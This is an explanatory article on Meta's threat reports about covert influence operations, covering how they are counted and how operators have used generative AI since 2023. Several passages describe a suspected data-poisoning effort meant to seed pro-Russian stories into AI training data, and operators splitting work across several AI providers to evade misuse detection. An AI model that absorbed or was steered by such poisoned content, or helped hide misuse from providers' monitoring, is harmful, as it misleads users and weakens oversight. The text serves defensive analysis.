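# Meta's adversarial threat reports on influence operations and their use of generative AI

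## What are Meta's threat reports, and what do they count?

Meta's adversarial threat reports are public accounts of covert campaigns that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has found and shut down on its platforms. The series began in September 2017, when the company was still called Facebook. It first covered influence operations, which here means coordinated efforts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. In a typical case, people in one country run accounts that pose as citizens or news outlets of another country and post about its politics. Since 2023 the reports have also covered how operators use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

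Meta counts these campaigns in networks. A network is the set of accounts, Pages and Groups that Meta attributes to one operation and removes together, and each account, Page or Group in it is an asset. (A Page is a public profile for a business, a media outlet or a cause; a Group is a forum that users join.)

### Why deception is the offense

Meta removes these networks because their operators conceal which organization runs a campaign, make it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evade earlier enforcement. The content need not be false. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that most of what such campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from real supporters. For example, an operator in Minsk who complains about immigration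 on Facebook through invented Polish voters violates the policy, even though a real Polish voter could post the same sentence.

The operators don't have to be foreign, either. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) covers a network from Belarus that targeted Poland and one from Poland itself, whose fake accounts attacked the mayor of Warsaw and promoted the opposition Law and Justice party. Meta acted against both. At least under the 2019 rules, though, origin affected how severe the response was. Meta removed whatever was directly involved in a domestic campaign with no government behind it, but for a foreign or government campaign it also removed everything else on its platforms that belonged to the people and organizations responsible.

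Meta calls the offense coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB, and its definition has changed over the years. In an early takedown notice, Facebook (2018) described it as creating networks of accounts to mislead others about "who they are, or what they're doing". Two years later, *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) added that CIB typically aims to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. This purpose separates CIB from ordinary inauthentic behavior, which is mostly about pushing content to more people, often to make money. Gleicher's example was spam that looked like political interference, posted by people abroad who used American political quarrels to lure readers to websites full of ads.

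Meta later wrote that purpose into the rule itself. According to the change log on its policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, an operation had to be a particularly sophisticated deception centered on fake accounts to count as CIB. Its operators had to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, combine a variety of techniques in pursuit of "overarching strategic objectives", and seek primarily to manipulate public debate.

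In December 2025 Meta announced a revision that dropped the last two conditions. The current definition keeps the sophistication and the adversarial methods but replaces fake accounts with "false identities". The reports now describe CIB more simply as networks of assets that work together to mislead people using false identities, which is close to Meta's original 2018 definition. Meta also removed government interference as a separate category but kept foreign interference, which it defines as CIB whose operators are not in the same country as their audience. Under a new provision, if operators have infiltrated or taken over a genuine community, Meta may remove them and leave the community in place. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it made the changes to simplify the policy and protect genuine members of those communities.

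The revision makes counts harder to compare over time. A network with false identities but no clear intent to influence public debate could now qualify, though it should have failed the earlier test. The switch away from fake accounts may also bring in operations that real people run from their own profiles. Meta described several of these in December 2025, in which people probably in Russia hired social media managers in Africa, who used their own accounts to run Pages posing as local news outlets. The bystander provision may lower the asset count, since a Group that Meta would once have removed with the rest of a network may now stay up. Meta keeps one running total across the change, so the overall effect is hard to measure, but it is probably small so far. The operations in the August 2026 report still concern elections, parties and wars, and most of them would presumably have met the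 old test too.

### From single posts to a twice-yearly volume

Meta keeps a public list of its disclosures, which starts with an update on information operations in September 2017. For the next two years, the company mostly published a separate post for each takedown or batch of takedowns. It published some of these in a hurry. In July 2018, for example, Facebook disclosed 32 Pages and accounts before it knew who had created them, because they were connected to protests planned in Washington for the following week.

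In October 2019 Gleicher promised a regular CIB report. The first covered February 2020 and came out that March, and the company issued one for most months until early 2022. In December 2021 it also tried a broader format. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, by Gleicher, covered six networks, only four of which were CIB. One of the others, from Italy and France, had harassed doctors, journalists and officials with floods of comments ("brigading"). The other, in Vietnam, had filed false complaints against critics of the government to get them removed from Facebook ("mass reporting").

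Quarterly threat reports became the standard form, and Meta published thirteen of them between April 2022 and May 2025. In August 2025, when the next one was due, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) carried only a notice that the format was changing. Meta released the new version, which covered two quarters, on December 11 and said it would now publish twice a year.

The titles of the new reports can mislead readers about the periods covered. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) is titled "First Half 2026", but its CIB section covers only networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) is titled "Second Half" but deals mainly with the first half of the year. Together, the three reports leave no quarter out. However, the delay before disclosure has grown, and a network that Meta removed in April 2025 might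 not have been mentioned publicly until December. In 2019, Gleicher said the company would announce foreign and government operations when it removed them.

The reports now also cover subjects other than influence operations. In the August 2026 report, influence operations take up about a quarter of the pages, slightly fewer than fraud and scams, and the rest covers the security of AI models, terrorist organizations and companies that sell surveillance. The March report had sections on drug cartels and on apps that generate fake nude images. Meta aims to report "comprehensively" on the CIB networks it disrupts, but offers only a selection of cases for the other subjects. On its policy page, Meta promises only to share findings "whenever possible". It is safest to read the reports as a list of the networks Meta found and was willing to disclose, which may be nearly all of those it removed.

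### One entry, taken apart

Meta describes most networks in a paragraph or two, in a fairly fixed format. The entry on the Belarusian network in the December 2025 report is a good example. Meta first gives the place of origin and the target, then the size. It removed 4 Facebook accounts, 12 Pages and 21 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, and about 3,300 followed one or more of the Instagram accounts. The operators spent around $1,800 on ads, mostly in Polish zlotys and US dollars.

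The first three numbers add up to 37 assets. They indicate how much the operators had built, but not how many operators there were, since one person can run many accounts.

The follower figures count accounts that followed at least one asset, so somebody who followed five of the Instagram accounts is counted once. Meta counts Facebook and Instagram separately, and the same person may be in both figures, so 200 and 3,300 can't be added to get an audience of 3,500 people. Some followers may not be real people. Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that some networks used fake likes and followers to look more popular than they were. The figures also leave out anyone who saw a post without following its source. Follower counts are therefore a rough guide to whether an operation had found an audience,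 but they don't measure whether it changed anybody's mind.

The $1,800 is what the operators paid for the ads, and Meta does not say how many people saw them. This omission matters for a network with so few followers, because ads also reach people who don't follow its accounts. The currencies might hint at where the money came from, though Meta draws no conclusion from them here.

After the numbers, the report describes the campaign. The operators posted about Polish immigration policy and about Poland's relations with the European Union and Ukraine. Fake accounts ran ads in the name of Civic Coalition, the governing party, and promoted its policies in language that Meta believes was meant to provoke opposition voters. The network also spread leaked material that hackers had stolen from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

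The last element is the attribution, Meta's judgment about who was responsible. In this case Meta found links to Belarus and Russia but named no agency, company or person. It has sometimes been able to say more. In December 2021 Gleicher reported a network of similar size from Belarus (38 Facebook accounts, five Groups and four Instagram accounts) and tied it to the Belarusian KGB. The 2025 entry also omits the dates of activity, the number of posts and what first led investigators to the network.

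Each entry of this kind counts as one network, whatever its size. In the same report, Meta described a Russian network aimed at Moldova that had about 146 Page followers and spent $24 on ads. It also described one of the African freelance operations, which had about 621,400 Page followers and spent $107,300 on ads.

### Fake accounts are a separate count

Meta also publishes a much larger number, its count of fake accounts removed, which is easy to mistake for a measure of influence operations. According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9 percent of them before anyone reported them. The figure comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a separate series on the everyday enforcement of its rules.

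The work behind Meta's fake-account total is mostly automatic. Detection systems find many of the accounts within minutes of their creation, and a large share belong to spammers who want money. The total also includes personal profiles that people make for pets. It excludes the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks every day, so it covers only accounts that initially got through. The 99.9 percent is a share of the accounts that Meta acted on, so it doesn't account for fakes that Meta never noticed.

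This sweep may well catch accounts that belong to an influence operation. But a CIB entry requires people at Meta to investigate which assets belong together and where the operators are, and an account that an automatic filter removes an hour after its creation is usually never investigated in this way. A batch of fake accounts also doesn't count as a CIB network just because it is large. In August 2026, Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use, but it put them in the chapter on fraud.

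### The running totals

Meta occasionally counts, by country of origin, the networks it has disrupted since 2017. In December 2024, Clegg gave totals for the three countries with the most networks, and Meta updated those totals in August 2026.

| Origin | Networks by December 2024 | Networks by August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39 | 53 | 14 |
| Iran | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| China | 11 | 14 | 3 |

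By August 2026, networks had come from 81 countries and had targeted at least 135, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France.

The order of the three countries has not changed, but Russia's total rose by about eight networks a year between the two dates, up from about five a year before. Russia may have become more active, but Meta may also have searched harder or disclosed more, and the new definition of CIB took effect partway through. The count also depends on how Meta separates one network from another. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for its fake copies of news websites, used to be a single large operation. Meta now describes a family of smaller campaigns by the same organizations, which can add several networks to the total where the original added one.

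Iran's 41 networks represent fewer than 41 independent groups. In December 2025, Meta concluded that one organization, the International Union of Virtual Media, which is under US sanctions, had run a series of them, beginning with the first Iranian network Meta exposed, in 2018.

"Origin" also refers to where the operators are, which may differ from where the client is. The August 2026 report lists one network under France and Spain, with about 184,200 Page followers and $21,400 in ads. Its operators promoted military cooperation between Moscow and the countries of the Sahel, and Meta believes the freelancers involved were probably working for Russians who wanted to hide the network's source. Meta does not say whether it counts that network among Russia's 53.

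## What have the reports said about generative AI since 2023?

Meta traces the use of AI by influence operations to 2019, when a network in Vietnam and the United States gave its fake accounts portraits made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an AI technique that can produce realistic photos of people who don't exist. In 2022, more than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed had accounts with faces probably generated by a GAN.

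### November 2023: a short list

Meta's November 2023 report, written ahead of a year with many elections, discusses the challenges and opportunities of generative AI. Beyond profile photos, Meta could point to only a few uses by covert operations, and outside researchers had reported the main ones. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, had found AI-generated newsreaders in videos by Spamouflage, a long-running operation from China. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had found what was probably AI-generated audio in a doctored Spamouflage video, which hardly any real users engaged with. Meta had also removed a fake video of a statement by Ukraine's president in 2022, but it could not tie the video to any known operation on its platforms. Meta worried that covert operations would use AI to fake "hacked" material, but it had no evidence that known operations were doing so.

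The entries on the three networks in that report don't mention AI. The largest, a Chinese network of 4,789 accounts, took names and photos from elsewhere on the internet and copied posts that American politicians had written on X. Some of the copies still carried the "RT" that marks a retweet. Operators could get a lot of convincing American political text by copying it this way.

Meta concluded that known threat actors' use of AI had been "limited and not very effective". It expected its defenses to keep working because operators have to acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts before they can post anything. Those steps leave patterns in how accounts act and connect, whether a person or a model wrote the posts. Meta has relied on this argument ever since. AI-generated images had sometimes even helped investigators by drawing attention to the fake accounts that used them. For 2024, Meta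 was mostly concerned about volume and speed. It expected AI to help operators who lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to reach an audience, and to let them produce false claims quickly during a crisis.

### 2024 and early 2025: text, images and small gains

In May 2024, Meta described a network that it linked to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The network's fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and commented on the Pages of news organizations and public figures, including US lawmakers. Meta believed that AI had probably written some of the comments. Many of the comments had nothing to do with the posts they appeared under, and real users often called them propaganda.

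OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that the same operation had also used AI to write and edit articles and to invent personas and biographies for its accounts, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Ben Nimmo, who had co-written Meta's November 2023 report and had since moved to OpenAI, said that the operations OpenAI had disrupted mixed AI-generated material with human work.

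A network from China invented a pro-Sikh activist movement called Operation K, which called for protests in New Zealand and Australia, and shared posters for it. Meta's summary says the posters were probably AI-generated, but its detailed entry leaves open whether the operators used ordinary photo-editing software. Two more of the six networks in the report used GAN photos, and the entries on the other two don't mention AI.

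Meta said it had not seen new AI tactics that would impede its ability to disrupt these networks, or a broader trend of operators using realistic AI-generated media of politicians. At a press call, Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, acknowledged that AI might let operators work faster or produce more, but said it "hasn't really impacted our ability to detect them", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Meta IDs networks pushing deceptive content likely generated by AI*. His colleague David Agranovich added that AI profile photos and bulk spam had not been effective so far, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Dvilyanski was describing detection and Agranovich effectiveness, which are separate measures because an operation that Meta eventually catches may already have persuaded people.

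In August 2024, Meta said AI had given operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". Its main example was a Russian network built around fake news websites, such as Euro Top News, which claimed to be British. The sites published many stories that closely resembled articles from Fox News, Deutsche Welle and other outlets. Meta believed the operators had used AI to summarize the originals so that the copies would look unique. The operators also posted videos with AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube and gave their invented journalists consistent profile photos across the internet, many of them made with GANs. They mostly posted links on Facebook and Instagram, so much of the AI content was on other services, where Meta could study it but not remove it. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign of fake news sites, also used AI images and appeared to use AI to write and translate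 posts.

The February 2025 report makes no general judgment about AI but describes its apparent use by individual networks. Meta removed a network in Ghana built around an invented youth movement called Empowering Ghana, which supported Mahamudu Bawumia, the former vice president who lost the 2024 presidential election. Fake accounts, some with profile photos that were probably AI-generated, posed as journalists and activists, and others commented on the movement's posts to suggest local support. Meta cited OpenAI as its source for the finding that the comments were AI-generated. The company that runs a model can see the request that produced a comment, while a social media company sees only the finished text, which may give no sign of how it was written if it is short and fluent. The report also describes a network from Benin that posted apparent AI images about French politics from accounts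 with AI profile photos.

In its May 2025 report, Meta added little new about AI. The only use it named was for profile photos, in a Chinese network whose accounts posed as locals in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Meta didn't mention AI in its entries on networks from Iran and Romania, but those operators may still have used it. Meta linked the Iranian network to Storm-2035, an operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 for using ChatGPT to generate content.

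### December 2025: more efficient, but no harder to catch

In December 2025, Meta devoted a full chapter to AI. It wrote that operators had once used AI rarely and in improvised ways, such as for GAN photos and translations, but that many of the networks it disrupted were now at least testing it. The most obvious gains were in efficiency and scale, because an operation could use well-written prompts to do work that once needed cartoonists, graphic designers, writers and translators. However, Meta had not seen these savings lead to greater success, because it was still catching the operations early.

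AI translation also fixes the odd phrasing and bad grammar that used to help ordinary people recognize a scam or a foreign operator. Meta thought this mattered most where criminals deal directly with their victims, as in fraud.

Operators now often spread their work across several companies' AI models, perhaps to hide what they are doing or to find the model that suits them best. This makes misuse harder for AI companies to detect, because if an operator drafts a post with one model and translates it with another, each company sees only a fragment that could be innocent. Meta argued that harmful activity may be easier to identify downstream, for instance on social media, and that companies therefore need to share information. It gave the Ghana network as an example.

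Meta also raised the possibility that some operations target AI models rather than human readers. Portal Kombat is a Russia-linked network of news aggregation websites that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, first exposed. Several research organizations suspect that its purpose is to get pro-Russian stories into AI training data so that models repeat them, a tactic known as data poisoning. Meta presented this as a hypothesis and gave no evidence that it had worked, but it was taking steps to keep Portal Kombat's domains out of its training data and out of the material its models retrieve when they answer questions. It noted that the operators' intentions may not matter much, because many influence operations run websites and a developer that collects text from the web could pick up their content by accident.

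Meta concluded in the chapter that AI had not produced a "step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. In the same report, Meta mentioned AI in its description of only one of the seven newly removed networks, a domestic operation in India that used it for profile pictures, biographies, images, captions and comments. The Indian accounts also posted about hobbies and studies to seem like ordinary users.

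### March 2026: a military media wing

Meta gave its fullest description of AI use up to that point in March 2026, when it attributed a network to Inter-Services Public Relations, the media wing of the Pakistani military. The network targeted people in Pakistan, using fake accounts that posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a separatist insurgency. The accounts praised Balochi culture while promoting national unity and the central government.

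The operators used AI at several stages of the work:

- They used AI tools to identify potential targets for the operation.
- They used large language models, which generate text, to write polished posts, comments and articles in English and Urdu.
- They generated realistic videos of invented journalists, who appeared in interviews on the network's Pages.
- They used AI tools to develop and promote a website, *The Balochistan Diaries*, whose articles were probably AI-assisted too.

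The target research differs from the earlier cases, in which operators used AI to make content for an audience. Here, AI also helped these operators decide whom to target. Meta did not explain what kind of targets they were looking for or how well the tools worked. The operators also kept using old methods, such as stealing photos of real people in regional dress for their profile pictures.

Meta reported AI use in two of the other five networks in the report. An Iranian operation aimed at Americans gave its main personas, including a political scientist and a women's rights activist, several AI-generated photos each. Early GAN portraits were usually single headshots, so a set of matching photos made a profile more believable. A Russian network in Africa used AI for its Pages' branding and its propaganda. Meta reported no AI use in the remaining three, and its chapter on influence operations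 doesn't give an overall assessment of the technology.

### August 2026: AI in every network

Five months later, Meta reported that it had found generative AI in every influence network it described. The uses ranged from making simple profile photos to running automated systems that produced several kinds of content. Meta called AI a "near-standard component" of these operations and said it had previously been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced actors.

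That contrast is overstated if profile photos count as AI use, since most of the networks Meta removed in 2022 already used GAN-generated faces. The bigger change is that operators now use AI for much more than profile photos. Meta grouped the new uses into three trends.

Meta now routinely sees operators use AI to produce the text, pictures and video for a single persona or brand. Its example is a Russian network that invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and presented it as an academic institution in Israel. The network published a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that supposedly measured countries' independence, and cited it to argue that some were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU.

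On Instagram, the network's accounts posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Each had an AI-generated profile photo and videos of the same invented person talking to the camera. The operators also used AI to make biographies, research articles and graphics to support the personas. They placed fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites, so someone checking an expert's credentials could have found published work as well as photos and videos.

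Some of the names were real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute and listed real experts without their consent, including some of the Council's own. Šlerka (2026) also examined the institute in *International Burke Institute*, written for VSquare, an investigative outlet that covers Central Europe.

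Some operators have connected AI models directly to the software that runs their accounts. Meta described a commercial operation in Israel, probably working for several clients, that did this through an AI company's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In a method the operators called "Mother-Child", they set up main accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organizations or activists, then used clusters of automated fake accounts to post AI-generated comments under the main accounts' posts. The comments were meant to make the posts look popular and spread them further.

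Influence operators used generative AI in campaigns in Europe, Africa, Iran and Australia. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, for example, they created brands that criticized candidates and warned of the "Islamization" of the country. They also used a small cluster of bots to target the mayoral race in New York.

The comments were better than those of the STOIC network two years earlier, many of which had nothing to do with the posts they appeared under. Meta described the new ones as contextually relevant. But the task was easier, because most of the new comments supported the operation's own posts, while STOIC's accounts had to write for real readers on other people's Pages. Meta said that several networks were experimenting with this kind of automation, but it described only the Israeli operation in detail.

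In November 2023, Meta had seen no evidence that influence networks were using AI video widely and successfully. By August 2026, it had found such video in operations from Russia and Iran and in campaigns run by companies for hire. Some operators made videos of invented people speaking to the camera, and others made animations or video ads. Meta attributed one network to ANO Dialog, an organization with links to the Russian state. The network promoted a pro-Russian party before Armenia's parliamentary election and also targeted Armenians abroad. Its videos showed the same faces as its profile photos, which Meta said would previously have taken a lot of manual work.

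Meta says in a heading that AI video has reached "operational maturity". Its evidence shows that AI video has become a regular tool for influence operations, but not that viewers believed it. Meta inferred that operators found the videos useful from how many they made and how varied they were. In most of the cases it reviewed, forensic analysis could still identify the videos as AI-generated.

### What the case summaries name

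The report's nine numbered case summaries give a less uniform picture than the statement that every network used AI.

| Case | Origin | Main targets | AI use that Meta names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France and Spain | France and francophone Africa | None |
| 2 | Israel | Eight countries, including France and the UK | Automated comments |
| 3 | Iran | Nigeria and South Africa | Polished graphics |
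| 4 | Russia | Hungary | Content for fake news sites |
| 5 | Russia | France and other Western countries | Personas with photos and videos |
| 6 | Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe and the United States | Articles for fake news sites |
| 7 | Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | None |
| 8 | Iran | Azerbaijan | Images and videos with invented characters |
| 9 | Iran | United States | Some posts, of an unspecified kind |

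Seven of the nine mention a use of AI. In the other two, Meta may have found a minor use, such as a profile photo, and left it out of a short summary. If so, its statement about every network would be correct, but readers can't check it for those two.

The amount of detail also varies a lot. For the Iranian network aimed at Americans, Meta said only that some of the content was AI-generated. For the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network, it explained that the operators used language models to fill websites with unique articles, mixed political messages among them and credited the stories to invented journalists. This is close to what the Russian sites were doing in August 2024, so some of what Meta now calls near-standard is an older technique that more operators have adopted.

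One of seven case descriptions named AI in December 2025, three of six in March 2026, and seven of nine in August. AI use almost certainly grew in that time, but probably not as steeply as these counts, because Meta was also paying more attention to AI and may have become more likely to mention it.

### The verdict that held and the one that changed

Meta has said since 2023 that behavioral detection methods remain effective against operations that use AI, and it said so again in August 2026. It had identified the latest networks through their behavior, technical traces and connections, which operators find hard to hide completely even with AI.

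Meta has changed its view of how much AI helps the operators. In 2023 it called their use of AI not very effective, and in August 2024 it described the gains as incremental. By December 2025 it thought AI could stand in for whole groups of specialists, and in August 2026 it described AI as part of the infrastructure of some operations. These judgments are mostly about saved labor, and Meta has not claimed that AI wins these operations more supporters.

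Meta has also become less confident about the future. In August 2026 it said that defenders' advantage was real but "likely not indefinite", mainly because of agentic AI, models that can plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. It had not yet seen threat actors use such systems extensively. Agents would strain Meta's defenses more than better text or video does, because the company looks for traces of how operators acquire, disguise and coordinate their accounts, and agents could also take over some of those tasks.

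## How well does Meta's evidence support its view that AI has not defeated its defences?

Meta has argued since 2023 that operators leave traces when they acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts, no matter how they write their posts. AI mostly improves the posts and the disguises, so an operation that uses it should be about as easy to catch as one that doesn't. As evidence, Meta cites the networks using AI that it keeps catching.

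This argument is weakest in two places, because AI may change more than the content of influence operations, and the networks Meta catches may differ from those it misses.

### Where AI helps and where traces remain

Meta's investigators divide operations into phases using the Online Operations Kill Chain, a model Nimmo and Hutchins set out in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023). The idea is that defenders can disrupt at least part of an operation by stopping it at any one phase. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an operation registers its accounts with an obscure email provider and gives them AI-generated (GAN) photos. Investigators who search for that combination might find more of the operation's accounts before those accounts post anything.

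The model has ten phases. The table below merges two kinds of engagement into one row. It also leaves out two phases, testing a platform's defenses and compromising other people's accounts, because Meta's recent reports describe no influence operation using AI for either.

| Phase | AI use that Meta has described | Traces that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Building websites | IP addresses, devices, phone numbers, web hosts |
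| Disguising assets | Photos, biographies, videos, fake research | Dormant Pages that all change names at once |
| Gathering information | Finding targets | Requests that only the AI company sees |
| Coordinating and planning | Automated commenting | Matching posts or ads within hours or days |
| Evading detection | Rewriting copied articles | Proxy servers, shared spelling tricks |
| Engaging an audience | Posts, comments, ads | Accounts that keep boosting each other |
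| Enabling longevity | None | Links to accounts that Meta already removed |

Better writing would not hide some of these traces. In December 2025, Meta described how the International Union of Virtual Media, the sanctioned Iranian organization, moved many of its websites to new IP addresses at the same time in early 2024. The operators were apparently trying to hide their infrastructure, but moving the sites together showed that they were connected. The operators had also reused analytics tags and an unusual combination of website features, which led Meta to a web designer who had worked on the first Iranian network it exposed, in 2018.

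AI can hide other traces more easily. In August 2026, Meta noted that one group of accounts in the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network posted identical narratives in very short succession, which suggested the accounts were scripted. A language model could reword every copy, leaving investigators with only the timing. Behavior and content overlap more than Meta's argument implies, because some behavioral signals depend partly on matching text.

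Operators can also weaken behavioral detection without AI. The Russians who hired social media managers in Africa got mature, authentic accounts in the right countries. Meta observed that this outsources the phases "most vulnerable to platform detection", such as acquiring and disguising assets. When Meta removed one freelancer, the operators quickly hired another. Meta still caught the campaign, partly because the freelancers ran nearly identical ads within two days of each other and disguised words in the same way (for example, "fr@nce"). But hiring freelancers is probably the most serious challenge to behavioral detection in the recent reports, and Meta does not mention AI in its account of the campaign.

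The last phase offers some support for Meta's view. In March 2026, Meta reported that an Iranian network that had posed as Americans on Instagram soon came back after Meta removed it. The operators had given up elaborate personas in favor of speed and volume, and their new accounts did little except comment. Meta's automated systems removed some of these accounts, and its staff had to find the rest. The takedown had clearly reduced the quality of the operation. However, convincing personas become easier to replace as AI improves, so later operators may not have to accept the same drop in quality.

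### Use, evasion and audience

After the 2024 elections, Clegg told reporters that covert networks had largely failed to build a significant audience or use AI effectively, according to Carrier Management (2024). Dawn quoted him as saying that AI wasn't "a particularly effective tool for them to evade our trip wires". Like his colleagues in May 2024, Clegg conflated separate questions: how much influence operations use AI, whether it helps them avoid detection and whether it helps them build an audience.

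There is good evidence that influence operations widely use AI. Meta found AI use in every network it described in August 2026, and the real extent is probably greater because Meta counted only the use it could identify. The evidence covers only networks that Meta caught, but the others have no obvious reason to avoid such a cheap tool.

The evidence on evasion is thinner. Meta says that it continues to find networks that use AI and that it finds them early. To show that AI gives operators no advantage, it would have to compare how long networks with and without AI survive, and it gives start dates for only a few. Three of the networks it removed in the last quarter of 2025 have one:

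- A Russian network in Africa that used AI began in August 2025, so it lasted five months at most.
- A network run by Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, began in early 2025. Meta reported no AI use.
- An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan had been active since 2022. Meta reported no AI use there either.

The network that used AI lasted the shortest time, which fits Meta's view. But three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the list would leave out any AI-using network that is still running.

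Doppelganger provides somewhat better evidence, because its operators keep trying and Meta can observe their failures. Clegg wrote that Meta stopped the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to target the United States in October and November 2024 before any user saw the content. In August 2026, Meta said it was still blocking most of the operation's ads before anyone saw them. Doppelganger has used AI for images and apparently for text, so this does test the defenses. The test was an easy one, though, because by then the operation was mass-producing crude ads with no attempt to build personas. Meta also gives no figures, and it can only count attempts it recognized.

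In December 2025, Meta took the view that early detection had kept AI from bringing operators more success with audiences. But the report described AI use by only one of its new networks, the domestic operation in India, and that network had about 102,100 Page followers and 74,400 Instagram followers. Some of those followers may have been fake, but a network of that size doesn't look like one that Meta caught early.

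### What follower counts can show

The networks in the recent reports vary enormously in size, with and without AI.

| Network | AI use reported | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Personas, photos, videos | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Comment network (Israel) | Automated comments | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Domestic network (India) | Photos, biographies, captions, comments | 102,100 | 74,400 | $3,600 |
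| Network posing as Americans (Iran) | Profile photos | 15 | 41,000 | None |
| Ruposters (Russia) | None | 238,000 | 36,000 | $49,000 |
| Freelancers in Africa (for Russia) | None | 621,400 | No accounts | $107,300 |

The Burke Institute, which had some of the most elaborate AI personas Meta has described, paid at least $16 in ads for each follower. The freelancers in Africa paid about 17 cents per Page follower. This difference doesn't show that AI puts people off, nor do the Israeli network's 248,000 followers show that AI comments work.

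One reason is that the two networks with the most Page followers also spent the most on ads, which can attract followers however the operators produce their posts. Another is that older networks have had longer to collect followers, and Meta gives no start date for the Burke, Israeli or freelance operations. The audiences also differ. The freelancers posed as local news outlets in several African countries, while the Burke operators wanted their invented institute to pass as a serious source in the West. A paper on a respected academic site may serve that purpose better than thousands of followers.

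Fake followers can also inflate these counts. The Israeli network used fake accounts to boost itself, but even if all 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts that Meta removed had followed it, they would make up only about half a percent of its Instagram followers. The rest could be real people or fake followers from elsewhere. Meta wrote that the Iranian network had achieved "negligible engagement from authentic communities", despite its 41,000 Instagram followers.

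A fair test of AI's effect would compare one operator's results before and after it adopted AI, while its budget and target countries stayed the same. Meta has probably seen operations adopt AI, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

Nimmo's earlier work offers a different way to measure reach. In Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which came out in 2020, he sorted operations by how far their content travels:

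1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

On this scale, the freelancers' network would be in Category Two if its posts reached several communities but never left Facebook, even with 621,400 followers. The Burke Institute would reach Category Five if a presidential candidate repeated its sovereignty rankings, even with 400 followers. Meta's entries don't assign categories, and readers can't work them out from follower counts.

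*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that aim to go viral but works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. Some operators use AI personas to build relationships or join a community, and may need only a few conversations with the right people. The Iranian network was moving in this direction when it tagged real pro-Palestinian influencers, probably hoping they would respond. If AI makes this patient, individual contact easy, both follower counts and the Breakout Scale could fail to measure its main effect.

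### The networks that nobody lists

Meta's evidence comes almost entirely from operations it caught, so it is a poor guide to the share it misses. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that ten influence operations use AI on a platform in one year and the company catches eight. The next year there are forty, and it again catches eight. Its success rate has fallen from 80 percent to 20 percent, but its report in each year would describe eight networks that used AI and that investigators found through their behavior. Both reports could truthfully state that behavioral detection works against such operations.

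The report might even become more reassuring as the defenses got worse. If the 32 operations that escaped detection had the best AI disguises, the report would cover only the eight clumsy ones, and AI would look ineffective.

Some networks go unnoticed for a long time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found a network of fake accounts promoting the Indian army on X and Facebook. More than 400 fake Facebook accounts had promoted one post in August 2023, and 456 had promoted another in June 2024. NewsGuard's research director told Dark Reading that the find was surprising because the inauthentic networks his team tracks usually disappear within a week or two. That is mildly encouraging about platform defenses in general, but it covers only networks that NewsGuard noticed.

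Nobody can calculate Meta's success rate from a case like this. Calculating it would require a good sample of operations found independently of Meta, along with a record of which ones Meta already knew about.

### Tips from other companies

Other companies helped Meta find two of the AI-using networks that it has described in most detail. It found the Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI, and its investigation of the Pakistani military's network began with information from another company that it didn't name.

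The tip about the Burke network complicates Meta's statement in its August 2026 report that behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis had identified the latest networks. Meta may well have used those methods to find the rest of the Burke network, but they apparently didn't provide the first lead. Meta explains how it found the network in only four of the report's nine numbered cases. Three came from its own investigations and one from OpenAI.

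Meta might still have found both networks later without the tips. But the tips suggest that Meta can be slower than outsiders to detect operations that rely heavily on AI. With so few documented leads, it is hard to know how often that happens.

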